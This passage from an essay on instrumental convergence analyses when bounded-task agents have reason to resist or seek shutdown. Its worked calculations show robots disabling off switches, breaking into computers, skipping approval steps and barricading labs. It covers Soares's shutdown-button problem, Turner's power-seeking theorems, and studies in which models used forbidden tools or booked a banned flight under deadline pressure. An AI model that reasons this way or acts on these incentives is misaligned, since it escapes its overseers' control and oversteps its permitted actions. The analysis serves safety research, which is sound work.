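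Some drawbacks of control still matter to an agent like this. Control may be risky, as in the coffee case, use up something the task needs, or take so long that the agent misses a deadline. Having further tasks also gives an agent reason to hold back. Unlike a machine with a single finished task, one that has to make a million paperclips every year has later batches to lose. It can't spend all of next year recounting this year's batch, and if it provokes people into dismantling it, it will make none of the later batches.

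This can make a finished agent more reckless than a busy one. Suppose the million paperclips are in a locked warehouse, where they will stay whatever happens to the machine. The faulty-camera problem has left it with a doubt of 0.001, and recounting no longer helps. By breaking into an office, it could get an independent camera system that would let it find and repair 90 per cent of the remaining errors, for a gain of 0.0009. The attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success. In the other 99 cases out of 100, the owner catches the machine and switches it off, but the paperclips are still in the warehouse. The expected gain is

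$$0.01\times 0.0009=0.000009.$$

That is tiny, but the machine tries because it has almost nothing to lose. The coffee robot wouldn't tamper with its off switch if the attempt had even a 2 per cent chance of failing, because failure would ruin an errand that would probably have gone well. The paperclip machine accepts a 99 per cent chance of failure because its task is already finished. A penalty of 0.00001 for attempting the break-in would stop it.

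Thorstad makes the related objection that agents might value keeping their options open, and sometimes pursue it, without pursuing it so strongly that they cause an existential catastrophe. The coffee calculation supports him, since a gain of 0.01 is a weak reason that a modest risk outweighs. The objection fails in the warehouse calculation, because even a weak reason is enough when nothing counts against it, and a very narrow objective leaves out most of what people care about.

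Designers can give the agent a reason not to seek control by penalizing effort or side effects. The penalty can be small, because the gain it has to outweigh is small. This is an advantage of bounded tasks, since an open-ended objective might need an enormous penalty. The hard part is making sure that the penalty covers everything the agent might do.

### Protecting the result and protecting the agent

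A robot that guards a coffee cup and a robot that guards its own off switch both seem to be resisting interference, but one can have a reason to do so without the other. The value of staying in operation is the difference it makes to the result:

$$V_{\text{on}}=P(\text{success}\mid\text{robot stays on})-P(\text{success}\mid\text{robot goes off})$$

Before the robot sets out, the value of its survival is 0.99 if nobody else would bring the coffee, but only 0.01 if a second robot would take over and succeed with probability 0.98. The owner could therefore give the first robot less reason to preserve itself by keeping a spare. The first robot would still have just as much reason to get the coffee delivered, so it might lock the kitchen to keep out a thief.

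After delivery, the robot could put a lid on the cup and fix it to the desk. The lid works even if the robot is off, so a robot that has protected the result well has less reason to protect itself. If the robot might knock the cup over, $V_{\text{on}}$ is negative, and the robot has reason to switch itself off. For a task that needs continual repairs, such as keeping a leaky cauldron full, it is much harder to protect the result without also protecting whatever makes the repairs.

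One could try to remove the agent's interest in its off switch by including the switch in the objective. Soares considered giving the broom a utility of 1 if the cauldron is full and nobody has pressed the suspend button, or if somebody has pressed it and the broom is suspended. Even if an engineer could define suspension without loopholes, the broom would now have a reason to control the button. If it expects to fill the cauldron with probability 0.99 and to suspend itself successfully with probability 0.999, it gains 0.009 in expected utility by getting someone to press the button. If suspension were less reliable than filling the cauldron, it would gain by keeping people away from the button.

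Soares then tried adding a correction, $\theta$, to the utility of suspension, so that both settings of the button have the same expected utility:

$$\theta=\max_a\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{normal}}\mid a]-\max_a\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{suspend}}\mid a]$$

In the example, $\theta$ is $0.99-0.999=-0.009$. The broom no longer gains by pressing the button or by guarding it. But Soares noted that the broom then acts as if the probability of anyone pressing the button were zero. It would approve a software update that deleted all the code connected to the button, or build a helper that ignored the button. He wanted a broom that had no reason to influence the button but would still keep it working, and he said that nobody had yet found a way to get both. This problem arises even though the task, filling one cauldron, has a clear target.

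### Protecting the goal, and the timing problem

Finally, the agent has reason to protect the goal itself. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives the standard argument that an agent will never choose to alter its utility function, even if it can, provided it is intent only on maximising that function and can predict the effect.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goal. They distinguish *means-rationality*, adopting suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, choosing one's ends for good reasons. Instrumental convergence concerns only means. They argue that an agent that gives up a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

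Suppose that on Monday night the robot has the goal of bringing coffee on Tuesday morning. It then deletes the goal, and on Tuesday it brings no coffee. At no time did it fail to achieve a goal that it had, because the coffee wasn't due on Monday, and by Tuesday bringing it was no longer the robot's goal. Southan and colleagues claim that an agent that dropped its goal in this way would not be making an error in means-rationality. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely, and they don't predict that AI systems will drop their goals.

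The natural reply is that the robot went wrong on Monday night. It wanted there to be coffee on Tuesday, and it deleted that goal even though it could see that doing so would prevent the coffee. Similarly, a woman who wants to attend a wedding on Saturday but tears up her only train ticket on Friday makes her mistake on Friday, even though the train hasn't left yet. Southan and colleagues answer that deleting a goal differs from tearing up a ticket, because it leaves the agent with no aim to fall short of. But this answer judges rationality by whether the agent ends up failing. The more usual standard is whether the agent chose sensibly given what it wanted and believed at the time, and by that standard the natural reply seems right.

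A more formal reply is that the outcome depends on how the agent evaluates its own future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) studies three kinds of agent that are able to modify themselves. One kind, which it calls hedonistic, judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then. Such an agent does best by giving itself a utility function that awards the highest possible score to everything. Another kind, called ignorant, overlooks the effect of the modification on its later behaviour, and so may modify itself or not. Applied to the coffee robot, with a 0.99 chance of delivery if it keeps its goal, the possibilities look like this:

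| How the robot judges its options on Monday | Keep the goal | Delete the goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By Monday's goal, allowing for how its behaviour will change | 0.99 | 0 | Keep |
| By Monday's goal, ignoring how its behaviour will change | 0.99 | 0.99 | Either |
| By the goal it will have on Tuesday, which gives every outcome a utility of 1 | 0.99 | 1 | Delete |

Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind the robot that uses Monday's goal and foresees its own behaviour. It keeps its goal, and the timing problem doesn't change its calculation. But Southan and colleagues do show that calling an agent "rational" isn't enough to establish that it will guard its goal. Anyone who expects an AI system to do so needs a reason to think it will judge the future by its present goal, which depends partly on how engineers build and train it. Gallow also finds a bias towards preserving desires, but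 this is weaker than the "never" of the standard argument.

The timing argument may also prove too much. A switched-off robot has no active goal either, so similar reasoning would suggest that a robot makes no error by letting itself be destroyed on the way to the kitchen. Some people might accept that conclusion, but a robot that walks into a furnace halfway through its errand clearly seems to have planned badly, which is a reason to doubt the argument about goals as well.

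For bounded tasks, there is a less controversial reason to expect little resistance to a change of goal. By giving up its goal, the robot loses only what its further efforts would have added. Before it delivers the coffee, that loss is 0.99. If it has delivered the coffee and has a residual doubt of 1 per cent, the loss is normally no more than 0.01, and if the objective has closed, the loss is zero. The robot would then have little reason to resist if its owner gave it a new task.

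The exception is a new task that could undo the result of the old one. Suppose the coffee has to stay on the desk until the owner drinks it, and she now tells the robot to clear away all the cups. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the new goal would lead it to remove the coffee too early, accepting that goal lowers its expected score on its present objective by 0.2. The robot therefore has a reason to refuse or, more simply, to ask her to finish her coffee first.

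## An agent that minimises time

A broom that maximises the chance of a full cauldron can go on carrying water because extra trips don't count against its objective. If its objective were to fill the cauldron in as little time as possible, each lock on the door and each spare camera would use up some of the time it is trying to save. The goal and the effort of gaining control would then both be measured in time, so we can calculate how much control such an agent has reason to take. The figures in these calculations are illustrative.

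### The stochastic shortest path problem

Researchers in automated planning have a standard model for reaching a goal at the least expected cost, the stochastic shortest path problem. It is a Markov decision process with costs in place of rewards. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, define it by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, the cost $C(s,a)$ of each action, and one or more goal states. An agent that reaches a goal state stays there and pays nothing more. If $S_t$ and $A_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, the cost of following policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is

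$$J^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}C(S_t,A_t)\;\middle|\;S_0=s,\ \pi\right].$$

When the cost of each action is the time it takes, $J^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected time to the goal. The lowest achievable cost, $J^*$, satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$J^*(s)=\min_{a}\left[C(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,J^*(s')\right]$$

The shortest expected time to the goal is the time the best next action takes plus the shortest expected time from wherever that action leads. Suppose a robot can climb the stairs in four minutes, or spend one minute trying a lift that fails a quarter of the time, in which case it has to climb the stairs. Trying the lift takes an expected $1+0.25\times4=2$ minutes, so the robot tries it.

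The model has two conditions. From every state, at least one policy must be certain to reach the goal, and any policy that might miss the goal must have an infinite expected cost. The second condition stops the agent from avoiding costs by waiting in a state where the cost is zero. Researchers still rely on both conditions. *OPSRL-SSP* (2026), a paper on agents that learn to solve such a problem over many attempts, calls them standard.

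Engineers also use the time-minimising version on real machines. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave robots a reward of −1 at every time step until they reached the goal, so the quickest robot gets the highest total. A simulated arm learned more slowly with this reward than with one for getting closer to its target, but it eventually reached the target two to three times as fast. Four real robots learned from camera images with the same reward, each within two to three hours. The objective is easy to write because the designer only has to recognise success, not know how to achieve it.

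### Protection against delay

Suppose there is a probability $p$ that someone will switch the robot off during a job, which would delay the job by $D$ hours. A precaution takes $c$ hours and removes the risk. If the job itself takes $T$ hours, the expected times are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Without the precaution:}&\qquad T+pD\\
\text{With the precaution:}&\qquad T+c
\end{aligned}
$$

so the precaution pays when $c<pD$. If the risk is 2 per cent and nobody would switch the robot back on for 24 hours, the limit is 0.48 hours, or about 29 minutes. The robot has reason to spend a minute locking the door but not an hour building a barrier.

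A ten-minute errand and a ten-hour one justify the same precaution if the chance of interruption is the same, because the job itself takes equally long with or without the precaution. In practice, longer jobs give people more opportunities to interrupt. If the risk is 2 per cent for each day of work, a robot with 100 days of work faces two interruptions on average, with a total delay of 48 hours. A lasting precaution that takes a whole day is then worth the time.

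The robot will also compare precautions with each other. Suppose asking its owner to leave it on takes one minute and cuts the risk from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, while disabling the off switch takes ten minutes and eliminates it.

| Plan | Minutes spent on the precaution | Expected delay that remains, in minutes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 28.8 | 28.8 |
| Ask the owner | 1 | 7.2 | 8.2 |
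| Disable the switch | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The robot asks, but if it could disable the switch in five minutes, it would do that instead. Disabling the switch would save about three minutes, and the robot's objective gives no weight to the owner's wishes.

### How much preparation a job can repay

More resources could let the robot work faster. If $c$ hours of preparation would multiply its speed by $s$, the job takes $c+T/s$ hours in total, and preparing is better when

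$$c<T\left(1-\frac1s\right).$$

For a ten-hour job, doubling the speed is worth at most five hours of preparation, and multiplying it by ten is worth at most nine. Even an unlimited speed-up is never worth ten hours of preparation, because by then the robot could have finished the job without it.

An agent that maximises output has a limit of the same form. If it produces $r$ items an hour and has $H$ hours, it makes $rH$ items without preparing and $sr(H-c)$ with preparation, so preparing is better when

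$$c<H\left(1-\frac1s\right).$$

If $H$ is ten hours, the maximiser will also spend at most five hours on doubling its speed. The limit depends on how long the agent has to make up the time it spends on the improvement. If the time-minimiser has to finish 1,000 ten-hour jobs, one after another, it has 10,000 hours of work and will spend up to 5,000 hours, almost seven months, on doubling its speed. Each job is as small as before, but the robot now has reason to undertake a large project before starting any of them.

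These limits apply to the time the robot spends gaining resources, not to the amount it gains. Suppose it can double its computing power repeatedly, each doubling takes the same time, and the work speeds up in proportion. It should keep doubling as long as the next doubling takes less than half the remaining working time.

| Work at the original speed | Time per doubling | Best number of doublings | Computing power reached | Total time |
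|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 1 hour | 3 | 8 times | 4.25 hours |
| 10 hours | 5 minutes | 6 | 64 times | 39 minutes |
| 10,000 hours | 1 hour | 13 | 8,192 times | 14.2 hours |

A short job can therefore justify acquiring a lot if the robot can acquire it quickly. A steel mill takes too long to build, but renting servers or stealing a password may take only minutes. If a university takes two days to approve a request for more computers, a robot with a ten-hour job would finish sooner without them. But if it could break into the same computers in an hour and double its speed, it would finish in six hours, so it has a reason to skip the approval.

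Not every task speeds up this way. If eight of the ten hours are spent waiting for paint to dry, doubling the robot's speed saves one hour instead of five, so the robot has much less reason to acquire anything.

### When shutdown is permanent

So far, switching the robot off has only delayed its job. If nobody will ever switch it on again, and nobody else will do the work, shutdown is a dead end, a state from which it can no longer reach the goal. With a 2 per cent risk of this, the expected time for a ten-hour job is

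$$0.98\times10+0.02\times\infty=\infty.$$

Any precaution that takes a finite time and removes the risk completely is now worth taking. The robot would rather spend a thousand years on fortifications and then ten hours on the job than accept a one-in-a-billion chance of never finishing. Even a very modest task therefore seems to give the robot a very strong incentive to seek control of its environment.

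However, this result holds only if the precaution removes all risk. If the fortifications cut the risk from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, the expected time is infinite with or without them, and the objective doesn't favour either plan. A real robot can never bring the risk to exactly zero, since a meteorite might hit it. So a robot that literally minimised expected time would have no basis for choosing between its plans, or even for deciding whether to start work. Kolobov and colleagues illustrate this problem with an expedition to climb Mount Everest. Every route carries some risk of death, so if death has an infinite cost, every route has the same infinite expected cost.

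They offer two repairs. One is to make the penalty for failure finite. Their example is someone who has an expensive ticket for a concert in another city and remembers it only on the day. A private jet would almost certainly arrive in time, while a much cheaper ordinary flight involves a connection that the passenger might miss. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so it makes sense to risk the connection.

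Let $F$ be the penalty for failure, in hours, and suppose that a shutdown would come at the start of the job. Then the expected cost is $(1-p)T+pF$ without the precaution and $T+c$ with it, so the precaution pays when

$$c<p(F-T).$$

With a 2 per cent risk, a ten-hour job and a 1,000-hour penalty, the robot would spend at most $0.02\times990=19.8$ hours protecting itself, about twice as long as the job takes.

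The penalty $F$ also has to determine when the agent gives up. Kolobov and colleagues found that an agent still trying to reach its goal could otherwise be worse off than one that had failed. Suppose its only available action takes $\varepsilon(F+1)$ hours and leads to the goal with probability $\varepsilon$ and to a dead end with probability $1-\varepsilon$. Including the penalty, the expected total is $F+\varepsilon$ hours, slightly more than for failing outright. They therefore let the agent accept the penalty and stop whenever the expected total from continuing is at least $F$. With a 1,000-hour penalty, the robot would never begin a plan that it expected to take longer than 1,000 hours.

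The other repair ranks plans by their probability of success first and uses time only to break ties. This works for the Everest expedition, but it removes the limit that minimising time was supposed to impose, because the agent is again maximising its chance of success. A robot with this objective would spend a century reducing the risk of failure from 2 per cent to 1.99 per cent.

Kolobov and colleagues proved that, for any given problem, the two repairs give exactly the same best policies if the penalty is above some finite threshold. A smaller penalty may not do much to ensure that the agent completes the task. In their example, the agent chooses between an action that costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time and an action that costs 3 and always reaches it. With a penalty of 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so the agent has no reason to prefer the action that always succeeds.

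Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, objects that putting success first can make an agent too conservative. Otsubo's alternative is to choose a tolerable probability of failure and minimise cost among the policies that stay within it. Consider a robot with a ten-hour job and three plans:

| Plan | Time if it succeeds | Risk of permanent shutdown | Expected cost with a 1,000-hour penalty |
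|---|---|---|---|
| Start at once | 10 hours | 2% | 29.8 hours |
| Talk to the owner for 6 minutes first | 10.1 hours | 0.5% | 15.1 hours |
| Barricade the laboratory for 30 hours first | 40 hours | 0.1% | 41.0 hours |

With a 1,000-hour penalty, the robot talks to its owner. It barricades the laboratory if the penalty exceeds about 7,500 hours or if success takes priority. If the designers tolerate a 0.5 per cent risk of failure, it talks to its owner, and if they tolerate 2 per cent, it starts at once. If they tolerate 1 per cent, the best policy is to choose at random, starting at once one time in three and otherwise talking to its owner, which brings the overall risk to exactly 1 per cent. Otsubo's method produces random mixtures of this kind.

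A small change in how the objective handles time can greatly change how much self-protection it justifies. In the comments on *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a blog post about agents that accept a good-enough result, one person remarked that people usually want that result quickly. Another replied that such an agent would be maximising the inverse of the time to completion. When outcomes are certain, this ranks them in the same order as minimising time does, but it treats permanent shutdown very differently, because an infinite time has an inverse of zero, which is bad but finite. For the ten-hour job with a 2 per cent risk of permanent shutdown, the expected inverse is $0.98/10=0.098$. A precaution that takes $c$ hours and removes the risk is worthwhile only if $1/(10+c)$ is greater than 0.098, so it can take at most about 12 minutes. Minimising time would justify a thousand years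 of self-protection for the same job and risk.

### What starts and stops the clock

All these calculations assume that the clock runs until the job is done. Suppose instead that the robot loses one point for each hour until it is switched off. It would lose ten points by finishing the job but almost none by making a one-minute trip to the off switch, so it now has reason to switch itself off.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a general result of this kind for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. They treated death as the end of all observations and actions, and showed that this is equivalent to a reward of zero for ever. The agent takes any action that leads to certain, immediate death if all other rewards are negative, but avoids such actions if rewards are never negative and it has something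 to gain by living. Adding the same constant to every reward normally leaves an agent's choices unchanged, but here it can turn a suicidal agent into a self-preserving one, because the reward for death stays at zero.

They suggest using this as a safeguard, so that an agent would destroy itself if it became dangerously capable, but they acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be a risk. For example, a robot that can't reach its own off switch might try to frighten people into pressing it.

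Versions of the problem occur in much simpler systems. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of tests for learning algorithms, includes an environment with three states. The agent can move between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third and end the episode early. It should end the episode early when every step earns −1 and keep moving when every step earns +1. The test exists because many implementations wrongly give final states a value of zero, which biases agents towards ending episodes early or prolonging them, whatever the task requires.

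Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) studied agents that learn by imitating an expert in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*. In one environment the episode ends when the agent reaches its goal or touches lava, and in another it ends when the agent opens any of four doors, though only the red one counts as success. Agents whose rewards were always negative did worse in environments with such shortcuts, because ending the episode quickly was worth more to them than completing the task. Those rewards measured how closely the agent resembled the expert, not time, but they create the same incentive to end the episode early.

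Vasan and colleagues closed this loophole by keeping the clock running. In their example, a robot has 100 steps to reach its goal before the system resets it to a new starting position, and each reset costs another 20. A robot that runs out of time three times and then succeeds in 25 steps has a total of

$$3\times(-100-20)-25=-385.$$

The robot can't improve its score by failing. But each reset now delays it by 20 steps, so by the earlier formula it has reason to avoid resets.

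A third possibility is to pause the clock while the robot is off and resume it when someone turns it back on. A temporary shutdown then adds no time to the count, so the robot has no reason to resist it. But the robot still has a reason to prefer permanent shutdown, because the count would never rise again.

A designer could add a fixed time penalty for permanent shutdown, but the same penalty can be too small at one point in a job and too large at another. With a six-hour penalty and a ten-hour job, shutdown initially adds less time than finishing would, so the robot seeks it. If the robot can't reach the switch until it has worked for five hours, finishing will then take only five more hours, which is less than the penalty, so the robot has reason to keep everyone else away from the switch. To keep the robot indifferent, the penalty would have to match the expected remaining time at every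 moment. This is a version of the correction that Soares tried on the broom, and it has the same weakness: a robot that is indifferent to its switch has no reason to keep it working.

Designers also have to decide what counts as finishing. If the clock stops when the robot announces that it is done, the robot minimises time by announcing this immediately, before doing the job. If a sensor stops the clock, altering the sensor may be quicker than doing the job.

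The endless checking returns if the clock stops when the coffee really is on the right desk, although this rule sounds safer. Suppose the robot has delivered the coffee and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it chose the wrong desk. If it chose correctly, the clock has already stopped, so looking again adds no time. If it chose wrongly, the clock is still running, and looking again will save time. So the robot can only gain by checking, however confident it is.

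It works better to run the clock until the robot says it has finished, and to add a penalty if it is wrong. Suppose the penalty is 100 hours, and each check takes six minutes and repairs 90 per cent of the remaining errors. The first check reduces the chance that the robot is wrong from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, which saves an expected 54 minutes. A second check would save an expected 5.4 minutes, slightly less than the six it takes, so the robot stops after one.

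The limit $T(1-1/s)$ also holds only if the clock starts when the owner assigns the job. If it starts only when the robot begins the job, time spent preparing doesn't count. The robot could then have reason to spend a year acquiring computers to save a few minutes on a ten-hour job.

### Curing cancer as quickly as possible

In a well-known example from Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, quoted by Thorstad, people ask a future superintelligent system to find a cure for cancer, ideally as fast as possible, because someone dies of the disease every 3.5 seconds. Within hours the system has read all the biomedical literature and proposed millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumour, because testing the compounds on everyone is the fastest way to find a cure.

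The task is limited because one cure would complete it. But if the system minimises only time, it would treat consent and animal testing as delays. Suppose ordinary research would take ten years and mass trials would cut this to one. By the formula for preparation, the system could spend almost nine years gaining enough control over humanity to carry out the trials and still finish sooner.

Russell's reason for wanting a cure quickly is to save lives, but the objective measures time. Cancer kills one person every 3.5 seconds, or about 9 million a year. If the tumours killed 2 per cent of the world's 8 billion people, 160 million would die, as many as cancer kills in almost 18 years. A plan like this one brings the cure forward by only nine years, so a system that minimised deaths would reject it. The disaster depends on the designers using time as a proxy for lives saved.

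Thorstad replies that we can't assume a superintelligent system would take its instructions so literally. Literal interpretation would be a serious danger if engineers had to write every goal as a formula, but language models understand a good deal about what people mean and what people consider wrong. He asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It suggested sensible strategies, but when he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused because the aim was to save lives and not to cause unnecessary harm.

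He draws on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls on a language model to make and carry out plans, and that stores its goals and beliefs as ordinary sentences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast this with a system whose designers wanted it to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The system learned to flip the red brick over instead of stacking it. They argue that giving an agent its goal in plain language systematically addresses such errors, because nobody has to translate the goal into a reward.

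This is a good reply to the idea that a capable system would misunderstand the request, but Russell's system could know that people object to tumours and still induce them if its objective gives those objections no weight. The disagreement is about whether the instruction is the agent's whole objective. A language model interprets "cure cancer as quickly as possible" in the light of everything it learned in training, including a tendency to avoid harm. Other considerations can then outweigh speed, which is Thorstad's broader point about agents with several goals. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how reliably those considerations outweigh speed in its actual behaviour.

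In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tested what models choose when safe methods stop working. They gave each model a safe tool and a harmful one, told it that both would complete the task, and explicitly warned it not to use the harmful one. The safe tool then kept returning errors while the researchers applied one of six kinds of pressure, including a shortage of time. All six made harmful choices more likely, and under pressure Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79 per cent on their measure of how often a model picks the harmful tool. They also found a stark gap between what models said about safety policies and what they did. The tools were simulated and the setup pushed models hard towards the harmful option, so the results show that a model can break a rule it knows, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

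Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, came closer to Russell's example by making the rules the obstacle to finishing on time. When they increased the pressure, the share of rules that GPT-4o followed fell from 0.711 to 0.545, while its success rate on the tasks rose from 0.609 to 0.690. Asking it to check its plan for violations didn't help. In one case, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 09:00 without using air travel. It searched the railways, found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late, and decided to book a flight as an exception because the matter was urgent. Breaking a travel rule is far less serious than giving people tumours, and the agent was trying to meet a deadline, not to minimise time. But it had understood the rule and overrode it for speed. When Jiang and Tang removed the urgent wording and left everything else the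 same, the agent apologised and said that no permitted route was available.

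## What the theorems about most goals show for bounded ones

Each calculation so far has started from one known objective, such as one coffee or the shortest time. But instrumental convergence is a claim about most objectives, and several researchers have tried to prove it mathematically. Whether a proof about most goals also covers most bounded ones depends on how it counts goals, because "one coffee" is unusual in ways that affect the count.

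### Power as average success

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved the best-known results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used a Markov decision process with a finite number of states, each with a reward. The agent maximises its total discounted reward, in which a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its value. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so with $\gamma=0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its value. Turner and colleagues fixed the states and actions but left the rewards open, so they could compare what agents with different goals would do in the same environment.

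Suppose a robot can either shut itself down permanently or go to a junction and from there enter a kitchen, an office or a garden, where it stays forever. One of these four end states earns a reward of 1 at every step, and nothing else earns any reward.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well the agent could do on average across those goals. If $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest expected total the agent can get from state $s$ with reward function $R$, then

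$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can no longer change. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If each of the four end states is equally likely to be the good one, the off state has a power of 0.25, because the robot gets its reward only if "off" is the good one. The junction has a power of 0.75, because the robot gets its reward if any of the three rooms is the good one.

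Each further option adds less to the robot's power. If we draw each end state's reward at random between 0 and 1, a single end state is worth 0.5 on average, the best of two is worth about 0.67, the best of three 0.75 and the best of ninety-nine 0.99. Adding more rooms after that can raise the robot's power by at most 0.01.

### What "most" means

The result depends on which goals go into the average. If the only goal under consideration is to be off, then the off state has the greatest power possible. Turner and colleagues avoid choosing a particular set of goals by taking any reward function and considering every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. They then count. For a single reward function $R$, with $R'$ standing for each reassignment of its rewards, the claim that $f(s)\ge_{\text{most}}f(s')$ means that

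$$\#\{R':f_{R'}(s)>f_{R'}(s')\}\;\ge\;\#\{R':f_{R'}(s)<f_{R'}(s')\},$$

and this must hold whichever $R$ we start from. (Their full definition also covers probability distributions over reward functions.) Ties count on neither side, which turns out to be important for bounded goals.

To compare the options that two states offer, they look at how often the agent would visit each state under each plan it could follow. Let $F(s)$ be the set of these visiting patterns from state $s$, and $F(s,a)$ the set of patterns that begin with action $a$. One set contains a *copy* of another if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns the second set into part of the first. Two of their results are then:

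$$
\begin{aligned}
F(s)\text{ contains a copy of }F(s')\;&\Rightarrow\;\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)\ge_{\text{most}}\text{POWER}(s',\gamma)\\[4pt]
F(s,a)\text{ contains a copy of }F(s,a')\;&\Rightarrow\;P(a\text{ is optimal})\ge_{\text{most}}P(a'\text{ is optimal})
\end{aligned}
$$

States with more options tend to have more power, and actions that keep more options open tend to be optimal. The result about actions also requires that the agent can reach the states in question only by taking $a$ or $a'$ now.

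Copies have to match exactly, and they don't even in the robot's small world. The robot reaches a room one step later than it would reach the off state, so the visiting patterns differ. Turner and colleagues address this in their main theorem, which covers agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Timing then doesn't matter, and the agent tends to end up in the larger collection of end states. Such agents therefore tend to avoid shutdown, which is a single state they can never leave. Turner and colleagues use the example of Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player. One move leads straight to "game over" and the others leave thousands of possible futures open, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's score.

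An action that leads to more power isn't always the better choice. In one of their examples, an agent can go to a position from which it can reach three end states, or to one from which it can reach only two of those three. The first position has more power, 3/4 against 2/3. But for two-thirds of the reward functions, the best end state is one of the two reachable from both positions, and going through the more powerful position is a detour.

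### Goals that are easy to satisfy

The robot's goal so far has had exactly one good end state. A goal with a generous target has more, and the count changes:

| Good end states | Ways to assign them | Going on is better | Both are equal | Shutting down is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The ties arise because the robot needs only one good state. If "off" and the kitchen are both good, it does equally well by shutting down or going on. The theorem holds in every row because going on is strictly better in at least as many cases as shutting down. But when three of the four end states are good, going on is strictly better in only one case out of four.

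Now suppose that going on costs the robot 0.01 of what a good end state is worth, perhaps because somebody has to be persuaded to leave it running. Every tie becomes a reason to shut down. With two good states the count is three against three, and with three good states it is one against three in favour of shutting down. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the cost belongs to the route and stays where it is when we reassign the rewards. In general, if there are $n$ end states, of which one is shutdown and $k$ are good, a robot that faces a small cost has reason to go on in a fraction

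$$\frac{n-k}{n}$$

of the assignments. With a thousand end states, that is 99.9 per cent if only one is good, but 10 per cent if 900 are.

Few agents would value two outcomes exactly equally, so suppose instead that three end states have slightly different utilities between 0.999 and 1, and the fourth has a utility of 0. Each state is equally likely to be the best of the four, so going on is better in three-quarters of the assignments, just as it was with one good state. But it saves the robot from the bad state in only a third of those cases. In the rest it gains at most 0.001, which a penalty of 0.01 for going on would outweigh.

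A bounded goal isn't necessarily easy to satisfy. Almost no end state contains two strawberries that match cell by cell, so the strawberry task belongs with the goals that have one good state in a thousand. The count depends on the share of possible outcomes that satisfy the goal, and getting a single cup of coffee can be easy or hard in this sense at different times in one morning.

The agent's horizon matters too. At $\gamma=0$ the robot looks only one step ahead, and Turner and colleagues point out that neither direction has an advantage if the rewards of all states are independent draws from the same distribution. Their main theorem is at the other extreme, where the robot cares about its average reward over an unlimited future. It doesn't fit a coffee that is due by ten o'clock, because one morning makes no difference to that average. To express the deadline, we would have to include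 a permanent record of the delivery in the states, so that "off, coffee delivered on time" and "off, no coffee" are different end states. Shutting down before the delivery leads only to "off, no coffee". After a delivery on time, every end state the robot can reach is good, so it has no reason to avoid being off.

### Control as a larger set of outcomes

Tarsney removes the discounting and the rewards at each step. His agent moves through a finite decision tree, and at each point it can bring about any of a set of *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. It has more control when this set is larger.

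He then asks what an agent with a randomly generated utility function would choose if one option gave it more control than another. The random process may not favour any outcome over another in advance, may not rule out any utility function, and must have no chance of producing an agent that is indifferent to everything. Control is *weakly* convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose it as not, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to, and *absolutely* convergent if it does so with probability 1. Which of these Tarsney can prove depends on what "larger" means:

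| The option with more control offers | Strongest convergence proved |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other option offers, and more | Strict |
| Every lottery the other option offers, with room to spare in every direction | Absolute |
| A larger set, once we relabel the outcomes | Weak |
| A larger set, once we relabel the outcomes, with room to spare in every direction | Strict |

In the first row, the agent can still do with the larger set whatever it would have done with the smaller one, so it never loses. For some utility functions, one of the additional lotteries is better than all the old ones, and the random process has some chance of producing such a function. If the larger set leaves room around the smaller one in every direction, every agent that prefers some outcome to another gains, because it can take its favourite lottery from the smaller set and shift a little probability from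 a worse outcome to a better one.

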